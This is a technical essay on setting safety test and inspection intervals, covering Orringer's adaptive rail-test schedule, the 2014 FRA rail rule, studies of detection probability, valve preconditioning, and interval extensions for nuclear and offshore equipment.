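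The curve works much better when the rail deteriorates than when the test equipment does. When Orringer doubled the rate at which defects form, service defects exceeded the target by only about 10 percent, and the curve eventually compensated. More defects raise the total, which shortens the interval between tests. Worse equipment leaves the total unchanged, but more of the defects are found in service and fewer in tests, so the railroad needs a separate count of service defects to notice the problem.

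A schedule that used only the test results could lengthen the interval when it should shorten it. If the test equipment got worse, the tests would detect fewer defects and the rail would seem to have improved. On Orringer's 60-mile line, the 20 detected defects would not show whether the tests had missed one defect or 19. The visual inspection rule for mechanical snubbers has the same weakness.

Union Pacific had evidence of such a problem in the early 1990s. Tang, Perlman and Orringer (1995) report in *Simulation Model for Risk/Benefit Evaluation of Rail Inspection Programs* that the railroad tested more often than federal rules required, but that three years of records suggested its tests were missing a growing share of defects. In their simulation, either testing more often or using better equipment reduced the share missed.

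A service defect can occur even if the previous test worked properly, because the crack may have been too small to detect at the time or may not have existed yet. This matters little when choosing the interval, because testing sooner helps in both cases. But if the test can never detect that kind of defect, the railroad will keep shortening the interval without reducing the number of service defects.

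Small counts are also unreliable. A 35-mile line that exactly meets the target should have 3.5 service defects per interval on average, but by chance it will have five or more about 27 percent of the time. In another of Orringer's examples, a ten-mile line has no service defects in 14 MGT, and the procedure lengthens its interval to 21 MGT. But a ten-mile line with a true rate of 0.1 per mile would have no service defects 37 percent of the time. Orringer suggests applying the method to stretches of 20 to 50 miles, which are long enough to average out some of this variation but short enough to keep local problems visible.

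### Simulated disturbances

Orringer tried the schedule on simulated track, starting with new rail and a first test at 100 MGT. On a mixed-freight line where everything matched the assumptions, the schedule gave intervals longer than the usual 20 MGT for the first 13 years and shorter ones from year 21. Over 29 years the number of tests was about the same as with a constant interval, and service defects stayed close to the target. Orringer then changed the conditions:

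| Simulated change | Test intervals | Service defects |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trains, with cracks growing to failure in 32 MGT instead of 40 | Settled slightly below the master curve | Somewhat above target, but acceptable until near the end of six years |
| Only one rail in five can develop fatigue cracks | Lengthened from year 11, as the weak rails disappeared | Near target |
| Rail lives vary 10 percent more or less than assumed | Slightly shorter or longer on average | Near target |
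| Tests about 10 percent better at detecting defects | Slightly longer on average | Near target |
| A third of the rails deteriorate suddenly in year 10 | Shortened late, then by more than necessary | Above target for two intervals, then down to zero |
| Cracks grow to failure in 20 MGT every winter | Short in warm months, long in winter | Barely acceptable for eight years, then too high for the schedule to control |

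The schedule could therefore follow slow changes and recover from a sudden one, but it failed in severe winters. Cold puts welded rail under tension, so cracks grow faster and break the rail at a smaller size. The many service defects in winter shortened the next interval, which fell in warmer weather. The good results in summer then lengthened the interval that ran into the following winter. The feedback arrives one interval late, which was about four months on this line. Orringer's remedy is to let the track engineer decide when in the year to test, and to use the algorithm only to check the average interval over a year or more.

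In the heavy-haul simulation, the 3/4 and 3/2 limits delayed the schedule's response early on. Orringer suspended them for the last few tests and concluded from the result that they were essential for keeping the rail safe when conditions differ from the assumptions.

These simulations are an easier test of the schedule than real track. They calculate average defect rates and ignore the length of the line, so they leave out the chance variation in small counts. Most also use the kind of crack model from which Orringer derived the schedule. The simulations are good evidence that the feedback is stable when the counts are accurate, but little evidence of how it would behave on a 20-mile line with one or two service defects per interval.

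### The trial on railroad records

Engineers at three railroads then applied the method, without the 3/4 and 3/2 limits, to a recent year of their own records and compared the suggested intervals with those they had used. The Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe examined 81 stretches of track, from 0.1 to 54.3 miles long, that carried between 0.2 and 52 MGT a year. On its busiest single track, the suggested intervals were one to about two times as long as the actual ones. For many lightly used stretches, the suggested interval was five years or more, although the railroad was testing them two to four times a year along with the busy track on the same line. Orringer concluded that the method has little practical use below about 5 MGT a year.

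The Southern Pacific and Union Pacific studied only busy single track. For this track, the method mostly suggested intervals equal to the actual ones or about twice as long, and in a few cases slightly shorter ones. Union Pacific also applied the method test by test. On lines with seasonal problems, the suggestions lagged one test behind the railroad's own practice, as they had in the simulated winters.

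The test interval can depend heavily on which failures the railroad counts. On one stretch of track, the railroad had recently replaced bolted joints with welds but kept the same rail. Counting the many breaks that had started at bolt holes gave a shorter interval than leaving them out. Either choice might be reasonable, since the breaks had happened but the old joints were gone.

The trial compared two sets of intervals but not their results, because the railroads did not operate under the suggested test schedule. It therefore did not test whether service defects would have stayed near the target where the intervals doubled.

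### The 2014 federal rule

Railroads later adopted self-adaptive scheduling on their own initiative, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Safety Standards; Improving Rail Integrity* (2014) wrote its central idea into law. The rule does not oblige them to use Orringer's formula. They have to test often enough to keep service failures below a yearly target:

- 0.1 per mile of track on lines in Classes 4 and 5, which allow the higher speeds;
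- 0.09 on lines in Classes 3 to 5 that carry either regular passenger trains or large amounts of hazardous material;
- 0.08 on lines in those classes that carry both.

Orringer's target was 0.1 per test interval, so for a line with two tests a year the general target is twice as strict as his. The further reductions for passengers and hazardous materials are small. On a 50-mile line they lower the permitted number of failures from 5 a year to 4.5 or 4, a difference that chance could easily produce.

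The rule also sets a maximum interval of 370 days or 30 MGT, whichever comes first, for most of this track. Without the limit in days, a line that carries 2 MGT a year could go 15 years without a test. The FRA lowered the tonnage limit from 40 MGT after a newer study found that cracks grew by an average of 5 percent of the rail head per MGT, compared with 2 percent in earlier work. That finding alone would have meant a test at least every 20 MGT, but the advisory group of railroads, unions and officials settled on 30 because crack growth is so unpredictable. If a typical crack does take only 20 MGT to grow from detectable size to failure, tests 30 MGT apart would give a third of such cracks no chance of detection. The target for service failures would then have to provide the missing protection.

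In the same month, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Self-Adaptive Algorithm for Scheduling Rail Tests* (2014) offered a spreadsheet to railroads without their own scheduling program. The spreadsheet calculates the number of tests for the next year from the yearly target, annual tonnage, number of tests, detected defects and service failures. In the paper's example, a line with 0.18 service failures per mile goes from four tests a year to five. The spreadsheet still assumes that cracks take 40 MGT to grow, despite the newer study.

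A railroad that misses its target must tell the FRA. If it misses the target two years in a row, it must either test every 10 MGT in the area with the most service failures or reduce the track there to Class 2, which slows trains. In Orringer's model, tests every 10 MGT would miss almost no defects. This response is strong, but it can come two years after the problem begins.

Each railroad chose the stretches of line over which it calculates its failure rate. The track workers' union and the National Transportation Safety Board objected that long stretches could conceal short ones with many breaks. For example, a 100-mile stretch with ten failures a year meets the general target even if all ten occur within the same five miles, a rate of two per mile. The union proposed checking every mile separately. The railroads' trade association, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), replied that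 fixed lengths would not suit each company's network and data systems. The FRA left the choice to the railroads but requires its approval for later changes, so that a railroad can't redraw a boundary to hide a bad area. It also said its specialists would look for clusters in the records.

The rule counts fewer failures than Orringer did. It defines a service failure as a broken rail caused by one of four kinds of fatigue defect. A crack that a track worker notices before the rail breaks no longer counts, nor does a break that starts at a bolt hole. The FRA excluded other defects because tests are more likely to miss them and because conditions other than fatigue affect how well tests detect them. The narrower count better measures whether the test interval suits fatigue cracks, but it leaves out many of the defects that tests are worst at finding.

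The targets and maximum intervals have not changed since 2014, according to a copy of the federal code on CustomsMobile, current to February 2026. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2020) gave railroads the option of continuous testing, in which the test car keeps moving and staff check suspected defects afterwards. The agency's *Repealing a Track Surface Requirement* (April 2026) amended the track standards again, but removed only a limit on how steeply the track surface may slope after it has been raised.

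Accidents caused by track faults fell 7.7 percent in 2025 and were 53 percent below their 2005 level, according to AAR's *Safety Record Fact Sheet* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of the rule's effect because they combine broken rails with other track faults, and nine of the 20 years came before the rule.

Cracks can also form in places that the tests do not cover. In November 2025 a freight train derailed near Fort Steele in British Columbia, and a punctured tank car released liquefied petroleum gas. NetNewsLedger's *Rail fracture behind B.C. gas train derailment exposes inspection gap* (2026) reports that Canadian investigators found a fatigue crack in a part of the rail that the railroad did not routinely inspect. Test results could not have revealed this gap, but records of earlier breaks that began in the same part of the rail might have.

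## Experiments on whether inspections find defects

If an inspector reports no cracks, the part may be sound or the inspector may have missed a crack, and the record doesn't show which. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by having inspectors examine parts with known flaws. They have done this with rails and bridges, and psychologists have run similar experiments with images on a screen.

### Known cracks in rails

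The railroad industry has a test track near Pueblo, Colorado, that contains defective rail from six major railroads. Staff first mapped the defects by eye and with hand-held ultrasonic probes, and sometimes with X-rays. An ultrasonic probe sends sound into the steel, and an unexpected echo may come from a crack. Jeffrey and Peterson (1999), in *Assessment of Rail Flaw Inspection Data*, analysed test runs by six inspection vehicles over the same 49 defects. Together the vehicles made 213 of 294 possible detections, or 72 percent. The worst vehicle found 32 defects and the best found 38.

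For 44 of the defects, staff had measured the size as a share of the rail head's cross-section. The vehicles found large defects much more reliably than small ones:

| Share of rail head | Number of defects | Detections by the six vehicles | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 19 | 69 of 114 | 61% |
| 11–20% | 11 | 46 of 66 | 70% |
| 21–30% | 7 | 38 of 42 | 90% |
| Over 30% | 7 | 39 of 42 | 93% |

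A detection-probability curve turns such counts into a continuous relation between the size of a defect and the chance of finding it. Researchers record each attempt as a hit or a miss and fit an equation to the results. Jeffrey and Peterson used logistic regression, which assumes that the odds of detection rise by a constant factor for each extra unit of size. Here the odds doubled for every 10 percentage points of the rail head. If a is the size in percent and p is the detection probability, their results correspond to

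ln[p/(1 − p)] = 0.07a − 0.02.

The curve gives a detection probability of 66 percent for a crack that covers 10 percent of the rail head, 85 percent for one that covers 25 percent, and 97 percent for one that covers half. For small cracks, the probability is lower than in the industry's guideline, which assumed 78 percent for a crack that covers 10 percent of the rail head.

The curve also shows how many more cracks would escape detection with a longer interval. Suppose a crack covers 10 percent of the rail head at one inspection, 30 percent at the next and 50 percent at the one after. About one such crack in 900 would escape all three inspections. If the railroad doubled the interval, skipping the middle inspection, about one in 100 would escape both remaining inspections.

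That calculation and the formula for repeated clean tests both assume that misses are independent, but the test-track results suggest they are not. If every defect had the same 72 percent chance of detection on each run, about seven of the 49 defects should have been found by all six vehicles. The actual number was 17. Nine defects were found by two or fewer vehicles, compared with an expected two or three. Defect size explains part of this, but equipment seems to matter too. The same two vehicles found both of the cracks at bolt holes, and the other four missed both. A railroad that kept using one of those four might get clean results for years whether or not its bolt holes were cracked.

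The test track has its own biases. Apart from some artificial flaws, its defects had already been found in service, and the inspection companies had a say in which ones to include. Jeffrey and Peterson also don't report how many false alarms occurred on the track, although a vehicle can raise its detection rate by flagging more places. They report that in ordinary service, 70 to 80 percent of the vehicles' indications prove false when a worker checks them by hand.

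The worker doing the hand check can also miss a real crack, which turns a correct detection into a clean result. Bruzek, Einbinder and Tunna (2026), in *Application of MAPOD to Handheld Ultrasonic Rail Flaw Inspection*, a report for the Federal Railroad Administration, estimated how often this kind of inspection finds cracks. Physical trials are difficult, they explain, because a small trial can give a very imprecise estimate. In their illustration, a trial on 30 flaws puts the chance of finding a crack of size 25 percent at 40 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 96 percent. Good practice is to have at least 30 samples of each size, and someone has to break the rails open afterwards to confirm what was inside.

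Bruzek and colleagues therefore simulated the inspections on a computer. They ran 32 simulated inspections for each of 16 crack widths from 5 to 65 millimetres, varying the crack's position, the shape of the worn rail and the probe settings. Over the 512 simulated inspections, the average chance of finding a crack of 25 percent was 95.8 percent, but a cautious owner would use the lower confidence bound of 93.6 percent.

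Even this bound reflects only the uncertainty from running a finite number of simulations. The result also depends on how strong an echo must be to count as a detection. Bruzek and colleagues had to assume this threshold because they had not calibrated the model against a physical flaw. The detection probability rises to 99.9 percent with a lower threshold and falls to 86.7 percent with a higher one. On worn rail in curves, the simulated inspections missed 14 percent of cracks of this size, more than three times the average for all rail.

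The simulation included variation in how operators set up their equipment, which the team measured in a separate trial. Three operators made 121 calibrations, and their results differed significantly. One operator who calibrated the same equipment six times in a day got beam angles from 68 to 70 degrees. But the simulation left out fatigue, poor lubrication and damaged rail surfaces, all of which could lower the detection probability. Jeffrey and Peterson mention six main-line derailments in 1996 caused by cracks that inspections had missed under a flaking surface.

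If the vehicle and the hand check fail independently, the two results imply that a railroad would confirm about 81 percent of cracks of this size on a single pass. This figure is rough because one result comes from old vehicles and the other from a simulation.

### Forty-nine inspectors on the same bridges

Most bridge inspection is visual. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) describes an experiment in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies examined the same seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. Researchers gave them all the same tools and watched them work.

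In routine inspections, the inspectors rated the deck, superstructure and substructure of each bridge on a scale from 0 to 9. On average, each element received between four and five different ratings. The researchers predicted that 95 percent of ratings would fall within two points of the average, and 68 percent within one point. If one inspector rates a bridge 5 and the next rates it 7, the bridge may not have changed, so a schedule that lengthened the inspection interval after a better rating would often be responding to a change of inspector.

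The study also included close-up inspections, which are supposed to find smaller defects. On a disused bridge, the researchers planted a simulated crack at a weld and removed the head of a rivet. The 42 inspectors had the use of a lift and up to three hours. All 42 noted the failing paint, but only three found the planted crack and only two found the missing rivet head.

A second bridge, still in service, had seven places where a weld appeared to be cracked. The 44 inspectors had 304 opportunities to report one of these and did so 12 times, or 3.9 percent. They also reported cracks in 0.6 percent of the welds that had none. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a clean report on a weld reduces the odds of a crack by only about 3 percent. Even 20 independent clean reports would only halve the odds.

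However, the 3.9 percent cannot be taken as a detection rate for real fatigue cracks, because the marks were probably not cracks in the steel. The researchers later tested the seven places with dye and magnetic particles, which should reveal a crack that reaches the surface, and got no response. An inspector who correctly dismissed a mark would be counted as having missed a crack. The loose nuts on the same bridge are better evidence because they were undisputed defects. Inspectors found them in 31 of 128 attempts, or 24 percent.

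The observers' notes also suggest that about 40 percent of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory inspection. Inspectors who reported no defects on the second bridge spent an average of 43 minutes there, compared with 66 minutes for all inspectors, yet they rated their own thoroughness higher than any other group did. An owner therefore can't rely on inspectors' own accounts of how carefully they looked.

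Repeating the inspection with the same person may not help much either. In a summary of the study, the Federal Highway Administration notes that inspectors who found small defects on one bridge were more likely to find them on others. Its researchers also saw that inspectors who found few on one bridge tended to find few on others. A different inspector is more likely to find what the last one missed.

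### Rare defects are easier to miss

Those experiments gave inspectors flaws to find, but good maintenance makes defects rare in service, and rarity may itself make people worse at finding them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, in a rough imitation of luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

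Later experiments suggest two causes. People who seldom find anything stop each search sooner, and they become more reluctant to report something doubtful. This reluctance reduces false alarms as well as detections, so an inspector may appear to be getting more accurate.

Other researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, apparently because many had been hasty key presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in a harder search of simulated luggage. Gur and colleagues, in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant effect on accuracy.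 They measured how well observers could distinguish abnormal images from normal ones, independently of how willing they were to report an abnormality, so the measure would not detect a change in willingness alone.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from radiologists reading real breast cancer screening images. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. The difference is large, but the two settings also differed in other ways, since the radiologists in the later session knew that no patient depended on their answer.

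None of the rail or bridge studies above varied how common the defects were, so they do not show whether the effect occurs in rail or bridge inspection. It is plausible where a person has to search for defects, as when an operator watches the display in a rail inspection vehicle. It is much less likely in a test of whether a valve closes. If the effect occurs on the test track near Pueblo, where defects are unusually common, the detection rates measured there are higher than they would be on ordinary track.

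A clean record could in this way make later inspections less reliable. Suppose a company inspects 1,000 parts a year, and improvements reduce the number of defective ones from 100 to 10. With the error rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, inspectors would find 84 defects and miss 16 before the improvements, and find seven and miss three afterward. The parts would be safer, though the count of detected defects would slightly exaggerate the improvement. But a clean result would be weaker evidence that a part is sound, because the chance of missing a defect would have almost doubled, from 16 to 30 percent. Three independent inspections in a row would all miss 2.7 percent of defects, up from 0.4 percent.

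A longer interval between inspections has mixed effects on how well inspectors find defects. If defects build up with time, inspectors will find more of them at each visit, which should make them more alert. But they will also do fewer inspections and get less practice.

Airports try to counter the problem with artificial targets. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This makes targets less rare and lets airports measure each screener's detection rate. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in later periods when targets were rare. It is much harder to show the same benefit for real bombs, because screeners encounter too few of them to measure a change in misses.

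Artificial targets also have to resemble real ones. Screeners who learn to recognise the inserted images may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting real threats. A company could use the same idea for mechanical parts by adding recorded echoes to an operator's display, or by mixing cracked samples with the parts due for inspection. It would have to keep a list of every planted defect and make sure that no cracked sample went into service. It should also leave planted defects out of the failure count that sets the test interval.

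### Components that get help before the test

A test can also give a misleading pass because someone changed the component just beforehand. Suppose a valve must close within 10 seconds, but after months at rest its dry stem has slowed it to 14. If a technician greases the stem or moves the valve once to loosen it before the timed test, it may close in 8 seconds and pass, although it would have been too slow in an emergency before the test.

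The NRC calls this preconditioning. Under its guidance to inspectors, the practice is unacceptable if it changes the component in a way that makes it pass the test and could hide its as-found condition. Inspectors should ask whether the component would have failed without the preparation, and whether the plant routinely schedules maintenance just before the test. The guidance allows some preparation to protect staff or equipment, such as draining a turbine's steam pipe.

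Tests of emergency diesel generators can provide useful evidence even when the regulator allows preparation. Sudden starts wear out the engine, so the NRC's standard technical specifications let operators lubricate it before the monthly test and bring it up to speed gradually. Every 184 days, though, the generator has to make a fast start from standby. Over five years, that makes about 60 monthly starts but only ten fast ones. If all of them succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the generator fails to start at all is about 5 percent, based on the 60 monthly starts, while the bound for failing a fast start is 26 percent, based on the ten fast ones.

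Preconditioning is especially dangerous when past test results determine the test interval. Suppose that valve stems become too stiff to work eight months after greasing, and technicians always grease them just before the test. With a test every six months, the valves always work. If the owner moves to yearly tests because of the clean record, every valve will be too stiff to work for the last four months of each year. Each valve will still pass every test, even though its PFD will be 33 percent.

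The remedy is to test the valve before greasing it, which takes little effort. The first yearly test would then reveal the problem in every valve. The order matters because once someone has moved a stiff valve, nobody can determine its as-found condition.

### When to count a clean result

Before using a clean result to justify a longer interval, the owner needs a measured detection probability for the defect in question, at the size the inspection has to catch. The trial that measures it should use the normal staff and equipment in realistic conditions. A common standard in non-destructive testing is 95 percent confidence that the detection probability is at least 90 percent. Inspectors can meet it by finding all of 29 known flaws, because with a detection probability of 90 percent they would have just under a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.9²⁹). If they miss one, they need to find 45 out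 of 46.

The owner can then correct the bound on the failure rate. If an inspection reveals only a share p of failures, and repeating it does not reveal the rest, H hours with no failures found support

L < 3/(pH).

The bound is 38 percent higher than for a perfect inspection if the detection rate is 72 percent, as on the rail test track, and would be 25 times higher if the rate were 3.9 percent.

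The record should also include which parts the inspector examined, by what method, and whether anyone had cleaned, moved or adjusted them beforehand. A weld that nobody examined closely should not count as free of defects, and a valve that passed only after greasing should count as a failure if it would have been too slow without the grease. If nobody knows how the valve would have performed, the result is not evidence of its as-found condition, and the owner should keep the current interval until a test without preparation shows how it performs.

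## Operating experience after intervals were changed

There is a good case for testing many safety components less often. Most tests find nothing, and alarms, operators on their rounds and ordinary use reveal many failures without a test. Testing can also wear out an engine, leave a valve in the wrong position or disturb a running reactor. If this is right, plants that lengthened their test intervals should have lost little protection, and a few may have gained some.

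### Nuclear plants that set their own intervals

An American nuclear plant's technical specifications are legally binding and list the tests it must do. In 2007 the NRC approved NEI 04-10, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association. A plant that adopts it moves most of its test intervals out of the technical specifications and into its own Surveillance Frequency Control Program. The plant can then change those intervals without asking the NRC, although the technical specifications still prescribe the tests.

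Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, explain how a plant calculates the risk of a change. Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describe the later steps. In outline:

1. Engineers list the components that the test covers. They check whether the plant's risk model, which calculates how often accidents should happen, includes these components and their common-cause failures.
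2. They calculate how much the longer interval would raise the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material, both for this change alone and for all the plant's changes together.
3. If the model leaves the component out, they may argue from its function that the effect is negligible, or make a deliberately pessimistic calculation. The result must stay below one extra case of core damage in 10 million years and one extra large early release in 100 million.
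4. They repeat the calculation with the component's failure probability tripled.
5. A panel of maintenance experts, the test coordinator and a specialist reviews the results, along with the component's history and the manufacturer's advice.
6. After the change, the plant monitors the component and periodically reassesses the programme.

A plant may go ahead even if the calculation with a tripled failure probability exceeds the limits, as long as the original calculation meets them and the panel has other reasons for confidence.

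The calculation can also leave out the purpose of a component. In one of Nguyen and Kitzmiller's examples, a plant doubles the test interval, from 18 to 36 months, for valves that add a chemical to the containment spray. The chemical helps to remove radioactive iodine from the air after an accident. It does not prevent core damage or affect whether a release counts as large, so the calculated increase in risk is zero, and would be zero even if the plant never tested the valves.

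Sirén and Jänkälä (2016), in *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals*, reviewed 57 test intervals at their employer's Loviisa plant in Finland. They limited the combined increase in calculated risk from all changes to 1 percent. Twenty-seven intervals qualified for extension, 19 of them from four weeks to twelve. Together, these extensions would raise the frequency of core damage by 0.91 percent and of large releases by 0.45 percent. One extension would reduce the risk, because testing certain isolation valves requires operators to stop and restart the cooling of the fuel pool.

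Extending 12 of the 30 unchanged intervals would have added too much risk. Extending some of the others would have meant testing all the redundant systems together during the yearly shutdown instead of in turn, so common-cause failures could have stayed hidden for much longer.

Loviisa's failure history supports part of the case for fewer tests, since 32 percent of failures came to light without one. For measuring instruments the share was 94 percent, but for standby pumps it was only 12 percent. Sirén and Jänkälä assumed that a longer interval affects only the failures that tests find. If r is the share found in other ways, the component's unavailability grows by a factor of

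r + (1 − r) × (new interval / old interval).

Tripling the interval therefore multiplies the unavailability of a standby pump by 2.8. For valves, where r is 41 percent, the factor is 2.2. However, failures found by tests cause much more than 59 percent of a valve's downtime, because they last for weeks, while a failure that sets off an alarm may last for hours. If failures found by tests caused all of the downtime, the factor would be 3 instead of 2.2, and the calculated increase in unavailability would be about 70 percent larger. Sirén and Jänkälä note that their formula is most accurate when r is small.

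The reviewers also considered shortening two intervals. Testing an additional emergency feedwater pump every two weeks instead of four would have reduced the frequency of core damage by 0.26 percent, which they thought too little to justify the extra wear. Testing an additional diesel generator every four weeks instead of six would have reduced it by 0.34 percent, but the generator was fairly new and had failed often, and they expected the benefit to shrink as its early faults disappeared. When they wrote, the plant had made only some of the changes expected to have negligible effects on risk. The review therefore contains predictions rather than results observed after the intervals changed.

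### Estimating what an extension does to failure rates

American plants have the same difficulty with the last step of NEI 04-10. Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI* that a plant reassessing an extension can either keep its original cautious assumption or show from data that the component is still as reliable as before. The extensions they reviewed had assumed that the failure rate rises in proportion to the interval. NEI 04-10 does not specify a statistical method for the second option, and a single plant usually has too few failures to use one.

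Cofre-Martel and colleagues propose estimating the effect of a longer test interval from old records. An engineer looks at each past test and judges how likely the component would have been to fail if the test had come later. In their example, turbine-driven pumps at three plants had one failure each in more than 20 years. Three other tests showed signs of trouble, such as high vibration, and the engineer gives these a 70, 50 and 50 percent chance of becoming failures. Adding these probabilities to the three actual failures gives 4.7. A Bayesian calculation combines this number with a prior and the dates of the tests.

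The estimated failure rate rose almost linearly as the test interval increased from 3 to 12 months, mainly because fewer tests gave staff fewer opportunities to fix the pump. Cofre-Martel and colleagues suggest that plants could assume a linear increase and skip the rest of the procedure.

Their method makes good use of near-failures, but the result does not measure the effect of extending intervals, because they invented the signs of trouble for the example and the straight line follows largely from how the model treats each test. The prior also mattered a great deal, as the average failure rate was 0.002 with one prior and 0.007 with another.

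Failures at a few plants would not quickly show whether an extension had raised the failure rate. Three pumps that each fail once in 20 years on average should have 0.75 failures in total over five years. If an extension doubled the failure rate, they should have 1.5, but there would still be a 22 percent chance of seeing none. With 100 such pumps, the expected numbers would be 25 and 50, and a doubling would be easy to detect.

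Even an unchanged failure count would not mean that the extension had cost nothing, because each failure would stay hidden for longer.

### Containment leak tests

Containment tests have a longer history of interval extensions. The containment is the steel or concrete building that should hold in radioactive material after an accident. Local tests measure leakage through individual valves, hatches and seals. In an integrated test, staff pump air into the whole building and measure how fast it escapes.

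The NRC originally required three integrated tests every ten years. An optional rule in 1995 let a plant wait ten years between tests after two consecutive passes. From 2001 the NRC allowed individual plants to wait 15 years once, and in 2008 it accepted 15 years as a general limit. The longest interval for local tests of isolation valves rose from 24 months to 60 months in 1995, and to 75 months in 2012.

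Passing two tests is weak evidence that a particular containment is leaktight, because one with a one in five chance of failing each test would still pass both 64 percent of the time. The extensions depend much more on the record of all the plants and on the finding that the integrated test finds few leaks that the local tests miss. In a 1995 study, the NRC concluded that local tests can identify more than 95 percent of potential leaks, and that doing the integrated test only once every 20 years would hardly change the risk to the public.

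A later industry analysis counted 217 integrated tests, none of which found a large leak of the kind that only these tests can detect. It treated this as half a failure in 218 tests, or 0.23 percent. It then multiplied that figure by five, because a leak would stay hidden five times as long with a test every 15 years instead of about every three. This gave a 1.1 percent chance that a large leak is present. But the 95 percent upper bound from the same 217 tests is 1.4 percent, or 6.9 percent when multiplied by five. The case for the 15-year interval therefore also depends on the argument that most of the danger in a severe accident comes from radioactive material escaping by other routes.

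The main objection to longer intervals between integrated tests is that the containment building can corrode. Many concrete containments have a thin steel liner, and rust can start on the hidden side facing the concrete. In 2009 inspectors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a hole through the liner behind a blister in the paint. A piece of wood left in the concrete during construction had caused the corrosion. A visual inspection found this hole, which supports the NRC's decision to require several such inspections between integrated tests. But an inspector may see no sign of rust that starts behind the liner until it has gone all the way through.

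Longer intervals also produce much less evidence. A fleet of 94 reactors would have about 28 integrated tests a year under the original rule, but about six with a 15-year interval. At that rate, collecting another 217 results would take about 35 years. The older tests also can't show how a containment behaves late in a 15-year interval if plants used to repair their containments every three or four years.

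### Diesel generators and the rule that demanded more tests

For emergency diesel generators, the NRC once required extra tests after failures. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.108 (1977), the interval depended on the number of failures in the last 100 valid tests at a reactor:

| Failures in the last 100 tests | Longest test interval |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 days |
| 2 | 14 days |
| 3 | 7 days |
| 4 or more | 3 days |

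The rule that shortened the test interval after failures responded strongly to chance, though it seems a sensible precaution. A generator that fails 2 percent of its tests has a 60 percent chance of at least two failures in 100 tests, which would cut the interval to 14 days or less, and a 14 percent chance of four or more, which would cut it to three days. The NRC later accepted 95 percent reliability as a target for some plants. A generator that exactly met this target would have needed a test every three days about 74 percent of the time.

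The extra tests also strained the engines. At a reactor with two generators on the three-day schedule, each generator would be started 50 times in five months, more than in four years of monthly tests. Many of these were sudden starts from cold, which strain an engine the most.

Suppose a generator has a 3 percent chance of failing as it starts, no matter how recently staff tested it, and hidden failures add another 1 percent with monthly tests. Testing every three days would reduce the added risk to about 0.1 percent but would require about 110 more starts a year. If each start raised the chance of a later failure by 0.01 percentage points, a year of wear would cancel the gain. The additional failures would then keep the generator on the three-day schedule.

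The NRC abandoned the rule in stages. In 1984 it warned plants that frequent cold, fast starts were wearing engines out early, and encouraged them to do fewer. A new guide replaced the old one in 1993. In 1994 the NRC let plants remove the accelerated tests from their technical specifications if they monitored the generators under its maintenance rule. That rule requires a plant to set performance goals for unreliable equipment and correct the causes of failure.

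This is the best example of harm caused by testing more often after failures. But the evidence came mainly from engineers' and manufacturers' experience with worn engines, and no trial compared similar generators on the two schedules. Plants also switched to gentler starts, so the type of test may have mattered as much as the number of tests.

About 2 percent of generator starts failed in the early 1980s, whereas in NRC data from 1998 to 2002 the chance of failing to start or take up load was below 1 percent. Better maintenance probably explains part of this improvement. The figures show that plants could achieve high reliability without the extra tests, but they don't measure how much damage those tests had done.

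A failed start still calls for finding the cause, repairing it, and testing enough to show that the repair worked. Repeating a stressful test for months adds little unless the failures develop during standby. Loviisa also moved its diesel tests from every two weeks to every four after finding the shorter interval problematic, according to Sirén and Jänkälä.

### Blowout preventers

The offshore oil industry has also argued that frequent tests wear out equipment. In comments to the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the American Petroleum Institute and other trade groups said that the 14-day limit for pressure tests of blowout preventers required 53 percent more tests than the industry's 21-day standard (API, 2018). These groups had an interest in a longer interval because a rig cannot drill during the test.

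BSEE commissioned Argonne National Laboratory to study the question. *Examination of Blowout Preventer Pressure Test Frequency* (Grabaskas, Lindley and colleagues, 2019) estimated that each test takes a rig about 24 hours and costs about $1 million. A 21-day limit would save the industry about $413 million a year. It would also mean fewer high-pressure operations on the rig and fewer chances to leave valves in the wrong position.

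They then asked what would happen to reliability. A weekly test already shows whether the preventer closes, but only a pressure test shows whether its rubber seals hold. Grabaskas and colleagues therefore counted seal failures by how they came to light, using three earlier studies of 581 wells and the industry's reports on about 1,800 more:

| How the failure came to light | Earlier studies, 1997–2009 | Well reports, 2011–2017 |
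|---|---|---|
| Test before or at installation | 28 | 24 |
| Test after a potentially damaging event | 4 | 10 |
| Test after lining part of the well | 7 | 8 |
| During operations | 8 | 2 |
| Periodic test | 4 | 11 |

Grabaskas and colleagues conclude that the periodic test finds the fewest failures even though crews do it most often. They infer that most seals fail because of specific events, such as poor installation or contact with corrosive gas, and that the time between tests has little effect.

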